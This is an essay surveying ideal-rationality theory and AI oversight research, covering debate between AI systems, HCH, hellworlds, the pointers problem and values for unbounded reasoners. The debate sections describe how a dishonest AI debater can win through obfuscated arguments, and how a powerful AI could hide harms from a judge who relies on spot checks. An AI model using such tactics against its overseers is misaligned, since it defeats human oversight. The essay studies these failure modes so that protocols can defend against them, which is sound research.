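In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the theory of ideal rationality against the worry that it is pointless if people can't be ideally rational. She argues that ideal and ordinary standards use the same ranking of possible beliefs and differ only in which human limitations they take as given. For example, Kerry's library books are due by six o'clock, but at 5:40 she is an hour away. It is true that she ought to return them by six, and also true that she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both judgments apply the library's rules, but the second takes it as given that she will be late.

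Likewise, a person ideally ought never to forget her evidence, but if she has forgotten some of it, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. This distinction also answers the worry that philosophers who discuss ideal believers have changed the subject.

A critic can still ask why anyone should study the top of the ranking. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to theories of perfect justice, pointing out that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world.

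Carr answers that ordinary standards depend partly on convention. Lagrange's four-square theorem says that every whole number is the sum of four squares, as 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. If someone inferred the theorem from Peano's axioms in a single step, the inference could never lead from truths to a falsehood, but by ordinary standards it would look like a lucky guess. Carr argues that people rely on one another's testimony, so they need a small set of shared rules that everyone can manage. Different sets might serve equally well. An ideal reasoner can use every valid rule and does not have to choose among them.

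If Carr is right, philosophers can discover what perfect rationality consists in without first deciding which human limitations to allow for. But this does not help Sen's hiker, because by Carr's own account the ideal rules describe only the top of the ranking, not the order below it. We need a separate measure to compare two imperfect people, or one person before and after she learns some logic.

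### Getting closer to coherence

Julia Staffel (2015) works out such measures for coherence in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*. She considers two main kinds. One uses the money a person would lose to a Dutch book, scaled so that raising the stakes does not inflate the result. The other uses the distance from the person's credences to the nearest coherent ones. Staffel favours one Dutch book measure and a distance measure that corresponds to it.

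Her book *Unsettled Thoughts* argues that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. However, *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of the book, explains that only certain ways of becoming coherent guarantee an improvement in accuracy.

The person from the Dutch book argument who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain shows why. She could lower both credences to 0.5, or correct only the first by lowering it to 0.4. Either change makes her coherent. The table gives her sure loss when she buys a $1 bet on each claim, and her total penalty for inaccuracy:

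| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | $0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

Lowering both credences makes her more accurate whether or not it rains. If she corrects only one and it rains, she is less accurate than when she was incoherent.

In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek credits Staffel with showing that incoherent credences can always be changed slightly in a way that improves accuracy and reduces losses to Dutch books. He thinks her strategy needs a small adjustment before it shows that the change makes credences better at representing the world and guiding action. Few people ever meet a bookmaker who offers Dutch books, so smaller losses to one may be a poor measure of how well someone makes ordinary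 decisions.

Learning a single logical truth can also make a person worse off. Suppose that T is a theorem and someone has credence 0.6 in T and 0.4 in not-T. She then learns that T is true and raises her credence in it to 1, as ideal rationality requires, but leaves her credence in not-T at 0.4. A bookmaker who doesn't know whether T is true can now sell her a $1 bet on each claim for a total of $1.40. Only one bet pays out, so she loses 40 cents. Before she changed her credence, the two bets would have sold for a total of $1, so he could not have been sure of a profit.

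By other measures she has improved. Her penalty for inaccuracy has fallen from 0.32 to 0.16. A bookmaker who knew that T was true could previously have made 80 cents from her, 40 on each claim, and can now make only 40 cents. Her distance from the ideal credences of 1 and 0 has fallen from about 0.57 to 0.40.

Staffel discusses a similar choice of measure for cases where rationality includes norms besides coherence. One strategy uses all the norms together to determine which credences are permissible, then measures the distance to the nearest permissible ones. The other scores credences on each norm separately. If we treat "be certain of theorems" and "credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1" as two norms, the person's credences are now closer to permissible ones overall but score worse on the second norm.

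She can easily fix the problem by lowering her credence in not-T to 0. But T may bear on hundreds of her other beliefs, and she may not know which ones. So a procedure that corrected a person's beliefs one at a time and stopped partway could expose her to losses she did not face at the start, even if every correction was right.

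## 2018 to 2026: Can a limited judge be shown what its values imply?

A person does not have to work out the consequences of her values if someone else can find them and show her. The traveller cannot search 6 × 10^16 routes, but if a friend hands her a shorter trip than the one she planned, she can add up 20 distances and see that she prefers it. If an adviser could show people every important consequence of their values in this way, they would only need to be able to follow the arguments, rather than be logically omniscient.

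### Indescribable hellworlds

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether this approach could fail completely. *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* defines a hellworld as a world of very low value by our own standards, such as one with vast numbers of suffering simulated minds, though it might look wonderful at first. Armstrong wondered whether such a world could be terrible in a way that nobody could ever describe to us.

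It seems possible for a world to be bad in ways that nobody could explain to a human judge. People can understand only a finite number of descriptions, and fewer still without the explanation changing their values, as a ten-year lecture probably would. A powerful AI could presumably build a world whose bad features were too complex for any of these descriptions to capture. We have no reason to think that all worlds too complex to describe in this way are good.

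Armstrong then argued that such a world is almost impossible by definition. Our values come from us, so there must be some procedure for establishing what they are, such as reconciling our conflicting opinions or extrapolating them. Without such a procedure, calling a world terrible by our values would mean nothing. A trustworthy AI could at least tell us which value the world violated and which part of the procedure produced that value. Armstrong concluded that such an AI could keep us out of hellworlds by arguing against our plans, although he was very sceptical that anyone could build one.

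A 2022 reply extended the argument to indescribably good worlds. Some people worry that if we judge the future by our present standards, we might reject a wonderful one because we cannot understand it. The reply denied that such worlds exist, arguing that if a future still looks bad after careful thought and with the best tools for examining it, it is probably bad. The reply also held that a preference that cannot affect a person's choices must be weak, which limits how terrible an indescribable hellworld could be.

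One reader of Armstrong's post compared the question to Gödel's theorem. Some truths have no proof, so perhaps some worlds are bad although nobody can explain why. Suppose a machine keeps a prisoner in pain until a certain program stops, and both the machine and the prisoner will last as long as the program runs. For any axioms we might rely on, there are programs that run forever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. If the machine uses one of these programs, an AI could still describe what is wrong by saying that the prisoner will never go free. Armstrong's summary therefore exists, but nobody could prove from those axioms that it was true.

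Some good worlds are like this too. If the program were set to fire a weapon when it stopped, the world would be safe from the weapon because the program never stops, but nobody could prove it.

The point about weak preferences also has an exception. The traveller's wish for the shortest route may not affect which road she takes while she doesn't know the route, even though it is all she cares about. Some futures may also be hard to understand because they depend on concepts a person lacks, as William III lacked the concept of nuclear war. Better tools and more thought might supply the concepts, but the reply would then need a limit on how much the judge may change. According to the reply itself, there is no unique standard for what counts as explainable.

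### Short proofs and long searches

One such standard comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A method counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, as the traders in a logical inductor do, but here the limit depends on the length of the question.

Suppose the traveller asks whether there is a round trip of under 900 miles. If there is, a friend can prove it by naming one. The question is in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. If there is no such trip, her friend has to rule out every route, and nobody knows a method that produces a short proof of this for every table.

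PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The traveller could establish either of her possible answers within that memory limit by going through the routes one at a time and remembering only the best so far. Most theorists believe that PSPACE contains many questions that are not in NP, although nobody has proved it.

### Debate with optimal players

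*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one wins exactly when the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not hear about the beaches or the weather, because skilled debaters go straight to the point that decides the question.

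Two statements are enough for the traveller. Alice names a route, Bob tries to name a shorter one, and the traveller adds up the distances. If Bob would always find a shorter route when one exists, his failure to find one shows that Alice's route is the shortest. The traveller learns this without a proof that covers every route, but she must rely on Bob's skill and his desire to win.

Irving and colleagues show that a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two optimal debaters make polynomially many statements. The proof uses the known fact that every such question corresponds to a game with polynomially many moves, in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. A computer can quickly check who won, so one game between perfect players reveals the answer.

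One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and she says 97 and 76. Bob knows the upper half contains only 75, so he challenges that number, and Alice has to divide the upper half in the same way. After ten divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the primes below 10^100, this would take 333 divisions.

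The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for any question debate can decide, there is a version of the debate in which the judge looks at only a few places in the transcript. The number of places grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of places.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. Their practical proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim they say only experiments can test. They worry that human judges might believe whatever they want to hear, and ask whether people would give up a mistaken moral view after hearing a good argument against it.

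Contradictory values are a problem for debate even with perfect players. Suppose the judge holds the four conflicting beliefs about the populations A, A+ and B. Alice can argue from them that A is better than B, and Bob can argue just as validly that B is better than A. The outcome may depend on which belief the judge gives up when she hears both arguments.

### Humans consulting HCH

In 2016 Christiano described another stand-in for an unbounded judge. A man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise specification of a person's enlightened judgment.

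To solve the 20-town problem, Hugh could ask 19 copies of himself, one for each town he might visit first, for the shortest way to finish the trip from that town. Each copy asks 18 more copies a similar question, and so on until only home remains. For each answer he receives, a copy adds the distance to that next town, then passes on the smallest total. Nobody compares more than 19 numbers, yet Hugh gets the exact answer. The lowest level contains 19!, or about 1.2 × 10^17, copies of Hugh, so nobody could carry out the process directly.

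Irving and colleagues point out that recursion to a polynomial depth also solves exactly the problems in PSPACE, so in theory the two approaches are about equally powerful. But Hugh has to think of useful questions himself, while in a debate the opponent looks for the weak point.

HCH is not logically omniscient, because it can reach only the conclusions that people can reach by dividing a question into pieces small enough for one person. Like Leake's repeated day, it also makes a slow change in moral outlook hard to pass on, because each copy receives only an answer. Christiano also noted that if Hugh is wary of strange arguments, the result is more likely to reflect his own judgment, but the system will be less capable.

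### Shimi and Demski on values beyond PSPACE

In January 2021 Demski published a post on several related problems, including what it means for people to have values they lack the processing power to evaluate. He noted that if Armstrong was right, every bad plan would face an objection a person could understand, and debate would be a good way to bring out these objections.

Adam Shimi, another researcher, suggested in the comments that worlds seem indescribable because we are not logically omniscient about the consequences of our values. We would like a polynomial-length proof that a hellworld is bad, or at least a polynomial-length debate that establishes it, which would put the question in PSPACE. Shimi thought a logical inductor should eventually find such a proof, since traders could otherwise exploit its mistaken opinion forever, but the hellworld might already exist by then.

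Demski agreed with the connection, which made him pessimistic about Armstrong's claim. He thought that people with enough time for philosophical reflection might well point to important features of a world that are not in PSPACE. Shimi asked why a logical inductor could not deal with these. Demski answered that the logical induction criterion is stronger than PSPACE, and that he saw debate and methods based on HCH as attempts to manage with something weaker.

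Demski gave no example, but the prisoner's fate is one, since no program can determine in general whether other programs stop. The example is extreme because it requires unlimited time. In a world with a fixed size and lifespan, a large enough computer could run everything to the end.

PSPACE is also an awkward standard for judging a single world, because complexity classes describe how the difficulty of a question grows over an infinite family of cases. Any one yes-or-no question has a trivial program that prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. Someone judging one particular future needs debaters who can find the decisive objection with the computing power they actually have.

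### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests of debate with human judges and debaters, many of them on physics questions. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, they saved a copy of each debater so that an opponent could ask it what an ambiguous statement had meant. But they had no remedy for what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument built by a dishonest debater that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can locate the flaw.

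They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on existing computers. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She divides her claim in two by picking a number X and saying there is no prime factor below X and none above it, apart from RSA-2048 itself. At least one of these statements must be false, but Bob does not know which. If he could always tell, he could use this to find a factor. So he guesses, Alice divides the range again, and they almost certainly end at a number that is not a factor. The judge checks this last claim, finds it is true and declares Alice the winner.

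A judge who refused to trust long arguments in which a single error would be fatal could also reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano show two honest physics arguments that contained more than 20 claims even when only partly written out. To reach the right verdict, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

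The theorem about PSPACE does not help here because it assumes that Bob can find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class similar to NP in which the checker may use random numbers. In practice, the debaters could verify these conclusions with their own computing power. If the traveller had to visit 60 towns and Bob was a poor solver, she would learn very little from his failure to find a shorter route.

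A person or an AI may also know something without having a usable argument for it. An experienced doctor may recognize a disease at once, yet need hundreds of steps to justify the diagnosis to someone with no medical training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a human could judge is too long for the AI to produce.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the debater with the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computing power. According to later work, these rules require the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps a human can judge, which brings back the long arguments that debate was supposed to avoid.

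### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice divides her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
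4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

Alice earns more when Bob's error is larger, but only if she correctly identifies its direction. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice can do no better than choose at random, so nine times out of ten she picks a true subclaim, for which Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she earns very little. Like the prices of a logical inductor, Bob's probabilities need not be accurate in each case, as long as his opponent cannot profit from the errors.

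Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum reward, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. Second, for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without using much more computing power than she does, even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable.

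The computation needed for Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion when q is 10, so the theory requires Alice to use only a few subclaims at a time.

Stability measures how much a conclusion depends on individual subclaims. Suppose that each subclaim's truth value has a chance of at most ε of being changed. The argument has stability ρ if the chance that this changes the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. A small ρ is therefore better. Three examples show how widely it can vary:

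| What the conclusion requires | Least that overturns it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of studies, when two-thirds are in favour | A quarter of the favourable studies | 4 |
| A majority of studies, when 50 of 99 are in favour | One favourable study | 50 |
| Every step of a proof with 1,000 steps | One step | 1,000 |

The definition of stability matters a great deal. An earlier version of the paper used a different one, and its main theorem contained an error. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

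Under these rules, an honest Alice may lose if every argument she can find is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, because the rules provide no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They consider it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain human judgments. This is plausible when weighing evidence about a drug, but less so in mathematics, where people rightly trust long proofs in which every step is necessary. The traveller's problem is similar to such a proof, because if Alice argues that no shorter route starts with the first town, none starts with the second, and so on, all 19 statements must be true.

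### What spot checks can find

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then choose a subclaim to challenge, or win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published studies support her, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable do not support her, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If the argument has five levels like this, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. A few thousand debates would almost certainly expose her. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom would take about 9.5 billion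 judgments.

The guarantee applies to each question, whereas prover-estimator debate protects against dishonesty only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules that treat human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. Under such rules, debaters can ask for verdicts but cannot use any knowledge of how people reach them. To handle less stable arguments, researchers would have to stop treating human judgment as a black box.

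Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar limit without a second debater. They doubt that two AI systems would have equal abilities and that one of them would be truthful. In their method, a single AI proves to a human that it carried out a long computation correctly, where some steps depend on human judgment. The method works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, because the person then needs to check only a sample. They cite an earlier proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the person has to check them all.

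These results bear directly on hellworlds. The claim that most people in a future world live well is stable if a large majority do, so a judge could test it by examining a few randomly chosen lives, as long as she can recognize a bad one. But the claim that nobody is being tortured depends on every place in that world. If there are a billion places and one torture chamber, 1,000 random checks have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

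This world would not be indescribable, because anyone who heard the objection would understand it. But the chamber may be impossible to find, especially if a powerful AI has hidden it. Armstrong's argument therefore offers little protection to someone who thinks one such victim outweighs a great deal of ordinary happiness.

### Experiments with limited judges

In a small experiment in the 2018 proposal, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater, who could both see the whole image, took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The traveller's case is different because the judge lacked facts, while the traveller has all the facts and lacks only their consequences.

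Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explain that in earlier results debate tended to help when the judge could not see the text containing the answer, but had little or no benefit when the judge could see everything.

Their own experiment gave the judge all the information. Weaker AI models had to decide whether stronger models had correctly solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one version, only the model that proposed the answer argued for it, and in the other, a critic could also agree or disagree. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised these scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from recognizing wrong answers.

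The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims, for example by testing a proposed counterexample. In the two pairs that did not improve, judges checked much less with a critic than without one and tended to summarize its assessment instead. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

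Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. They could also compare every verdict with a known correct answer, but no such answer exists for whether a plan serves a person's values. If she changes her mind after hearing an objection, the objection may have revealed a consequence of what she already valued, or it may have persuaded her to value something else.

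## 2020 to 2026: Do limited minds have values an unlimited mind could apply?

An objection can reveal a consequence of a person's values only if those values already covered the case. The traveller's aim covers every case, because "shortest" has a definite meaning for any table of distances, even one too large for her to read. Values such as kindness or health may not cover every case, because people form them with a rough picture of the world, made up of things like trees, friends and illnesses, and an unbounded reasoner might describe the world without any of these. From 2020, several AI safety researchers asked whether such values would have a definite meaning for such a reasoner.

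### Values about things nobody observes directly

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) opens with an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. She would much prefer a world without the genocide, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks the two worlds equally. In a third world, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

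The AI learned from her estimate of how good each world is, but she cares about how good it actually is. Wentworth argued that it is hard even to define what the AI should have learned instead. A person sees light and hears sound, but she values things like other people's happiness, which she has to infer. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Her values depend on latent variables in her own model of the world, and another reasoner's model may not contain them.

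Saying that her values are about the complete physical state of the world does not help, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Her values are not about her own impressions either, since she wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

Her values also cover things she will never find out or even think about. She may want a relative who went missing ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, and she may value the happiness of strangers she will never meet. Wentworth explains this by comparing her model to a program that uses lazy evaluation, which computes each part of a large structure only when another step requires it. A short program can define an infinite list of numbers but compute only the entries that a user requests. Similarly, her model may cover billions of people, although she consults it only about the few who concern her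 today.

An unbounded reasoner could fill in the parts of a person's model of the world that she never consulted. This works for strangers, because her model already allows for people she hasn't met, but it doesn't work where her model is wrong. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A reasoner that uses her model will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts, so her wish has no obvious meaning in it. The pointers problem is the question of which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model correspond to.

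### Depression and ghosts

The ghost example is easy to misread as a case where nothing remains to be done, since if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) therefore adds a case where the thing people care about does not simply disappear.

People talk about depression as a single condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. Suppose they are right, but the full account is too detailed for any human to hold in mind. Suppose also that people want to eliminate depression, and they have an AI that tracks all the linked problems but has no variable for depression.

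The AI could try to convince people that it had cured depression, which would help nobody, or it could adopt the human model and lose the benefit of its own better understanding. Wentworth had suggested translating human concepts into the AI's concepts as faithfully as possible. Demski replied that there may be no good translation, and that he would not then want the AI to act on the least bad one.

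His own proposal starts from what the person believes about her concept. She may think, for example, that a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression is a better judge of it than she is. She then has reason to trust the psychiatrist's judgement over her own, even if she can't follow the theory. Demski suggests that an AI should use the models that, according to human beliefs, do well at tracking what people care about. On this view, a person's values come with standards for what counts as a better understanding of them, and a more powerful reasoner should apply those standards too.

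The proposal needs the person to have such standards, and in Demski's revised ghost example she is not sure of hers. A woman and almost everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors. When she explains why she is honest, works hard and is loyal to her family, she refers to what the ghosts want. Then she learns that there are no ghosts. Demski describes three ways she might react:

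- She gives up the explanations but keeps the values, so she still thinks that lying is wrong.
- She gives up every value that she had explained by ghosts and keeps the others, such as her enjoyment of beauty and dancing.
- She keeps the values that she would have had anyway and gives up those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

Someone with a perfect model of her brain could predict which of these she would do, but she might not accept the prediction as an account of her real values. If asked in advance, she would say that she'd be confused at first and want to think carefully, perhaps with help, before settling on anything. Logical omniscience would not remove the confusion or the need to think, because her old values and the news about ghosts might not entail any of the three reactions.

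One reader of Demski's post replied that most people have only a few values that depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect her family. This is plausible, but it is less reassuring for a concept that most of a person's values depend on, such as the concept of a conscious being.

Another reader objected that the discussion treated precise values as normal and the woman's uncertainty as an exception. Suppose someone lights incense and says it is for the ghosts. She may also do it to fit in with her neighbours, or because she likes incense. Different models of her mind fit what she does but differ on whether she would want to continue once she knew there were no ghosts. This reader held that most human values are vague in this way and become precise only in special cases.

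### When concepts carry over

Other minds are much more likely to share some human concepts. Wentworth pointed out that an alien would probably notice trees, because examining one tree reveals something about others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later gave conditions under which one reasoner's concept must be available to another.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must account for every connection between the observations, so that anyone who knew its value would learn nothing about one observation from the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, exactly when each observation alone determines her variable.

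Temperature is a good example. A measurement of any reasonably large part of a gas in equilibrium gives the temperature of the whole. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the motions of the molecules in one part from the exact motions of those in a distant part. Bob may never have heard of temperature, but any variable that explains why the two parts are alike must contain it.

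Bob's variable accounts for everything the observations have in common. Alice can work out her variable from either observation, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. The condition is also necessary. Bob could use either observation as his variable, so Alice's variable must follow from each of them.

The result also holds approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Another 1,000 flips would almost always give the same answer. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

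Wentworth and Lorell stress that such variables do not always exist. Suppose the two observations are how well a patient sleeps and how tired she is. If poor sleep makes her tired directly, the two remain connected even for someone who knows how depressed she is, so depression fails the test for this pair. The theorem also covers only concepts, and Bob can share Alice's concept of temperature without knowing how warm she likes her room.

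### Comparing plans without evaluating worlds

Even with the right concepts, a person cannot examine a whole world. Demski calls the resulting difficulty the amplified values problem. It is easy to say that people evaluate their options imprecisely, but hard to specify what evaluating them more precisely would mean. Debate, HCH and extrapolated volition each define this differently and may give different answers, and there is no agreed measurement of a person's values to compare those answers with.

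A perfect copy of her present judgement would not be enough either, because an AI that used it to search for the world she would rate highest could sacrifice everything left out of the summary she saw.

In a comment on Demski's post, Wentworth suggested that people probably never evaluate a world at all, even imprecisely. They compare actions, and only actions whose results differ in fairly simple ways. Suppose that a woman's values are a sum with one term for each person's happiness:

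U = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + ...

She is deciding whether to invite a lonely neighbour to dinner. The invitation would raise the neighbour's term from 4 to 6 and lower her own from 7 to 6.5, because she is tired. The other eight billion terms stay the same and cancel out, so she can see that the invitation is better by 1.5 without knowing any of them. She can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without having to think about him when nothing she does will predictably affect him.

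On this account, amplification would mean comparing actions whose results differ in more complicated ways. But small comparisons do not determine the large ones. A second rule might use the same sum but treat a world as worthless if everyone in it lives exactly the same life. The two rules agree about every dinner invitation and almost any other choice she will face, but an unbounded reasoner that considered redesigning the whole world would have to choose between them. She might find the choice obvious if asked, but her answer would be a new judgement that her earlier comparisons did not imply.

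### The button that can always wait

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) challenges the assumption that values are about complete worlds in the first place. His target is a view he calls reductive utility, which makes three claims:

- A world is, more or less, a complete physical description of the universe.
- A rational agent's preferences give each world a number, its utility.
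- A program could compute this number from the description, to any desired accuracy.

The view requires a lot of a utility function. If someone cares about beauty, for instance, her utility function must contain a rule for finding beauty in a list of particle positions.

Demski argues against the third claim with an example about procrastination. An agent has a button. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. The string 0001000... means the agent presses the button on day 4.

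No program can compute the utility from the string. If one could, then given a string of only zeros, it would have to report a number close to −10 after reading a finite number of digits, such as the first million. If the next digit were changed to a 1, the program would read the same million zeros and give the same answer, but the correct answer would be 10.

The agent can still have sensible expectations about the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will never press it, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3, and so on. After each day without a press, it rules out that day and scales up its other credences. If p is its credence that it will ever press the button, its expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10:

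| Days without a press | Credence in ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The agent can calculate all of this without examining an endless history. It also knows that it should press the button now, because doing so is worth 10 for certain.

### Giving values to propositions

The general theory behind this example comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, an agent gives a probability and a value directly to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "I will never press the button". There need not be any complete worlds underneath. The main requirement is that the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then:

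value of (A or B) = [P(A) × value of A + P(B) × value of B] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a woman is considering a week at the coast. She gives sunshine a probability of 0.75 and a value of 8, and rain a probability of 0.25 and a value of 4. The value of the week is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. She could divide the sunny week into one with crowds and one without, and divide each of those again. The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms assume that this can go on forever, so she never reaches a complete world, but she can decide whether to book without one.

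This suits a bounded reasoner, but it creates a problem if an unbounded reasoner is to apply the bounded reasoner's values. If she thinks crowds are as likely as not, her value of 8 for a sunny week is consistent with 6 for a crowded one and 10 for a quiet one, or with 7 and 9, because the rule requires only that the two average 8. Her present values therefore do not determine the values of the more detailed possibilities that an unbounded reasoner would consider. Under reductive utility, by contrast, the unbounded reasoner would have a complete function to apply.

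Demski prefers a version based on logical induction. The agent may revise its expected utility in any way that passes the same betting test as a logical inductor's prices. The agent is then uncertain about its utility, and further thought can change its estimate.

Demski admits that such an agent might still do badly. If waiting brings some real benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button every day while always expecting to press it eventually. No finite number of days would refute this expectation, and logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle. The agent would remain coherent but never press the button. He considers this a problem for anyone who builds such a system, and hoped to find a kind of feedback that would prevent it.

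### Kosoy's objections

In a review of Demski's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that an agent whose values concern particles has to redefine them whenever its understanding of physics changes, and that it seems more natural for its values to concern human welfare or paperclips. But she thought the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of how to do this. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and explain how observations change the values it assigns to them. It would also need theorems showing that the resulting rules give useful guidance. Demski seemed to expect logical induction to provide all this, but in her view he had not shown that it could.

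She also denied that solving this problem requires giving up utility functions. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them and replaces ordinary expected values with a more cautious kind, based on a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. She acknowledged drawbacks, mainly a restriction called the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy doubted that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute. Theorists do not yet fully understand rational agents with computable utility functions, and she thought it more useful to study the simplest cases thoroughly before generalizing.

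Her last objection concerns the button. The calculation in the table is easy because the starting credences follow a simple pattern. Kosoy replaces them with a process in which a series of coin flips at the beginning of time produces a random computer program, in a language where every program marks its own end. On day n, the agent presses the button if and only if the program stops after n steps. A computer can easily simulate this, and it can calculate the probability of a press on any particular day by trying every program that could stop by then. But the probability that there will ever be a press is the probability that a random program ever stops. This number is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

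To see why, suppose that someone could compute a number less than 1/2^50 below Chaitin's constant. She could run all possible programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped, until the total passed that number. After that, no other program of up to 50 digits could ever stop, because each has a probability of at least 1/2^50 and would push the total above the constant. She would then know which programs of up to 50 digits stop. If she could compute a close enough number for every length, she could find out whether any given program stops, which Turing's result rules out.

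In Kosoy's version, the expected utility is therefore just as impossible to compute as the utility, so switching from the utility to the expected utility, as Demski recommended, does not help.

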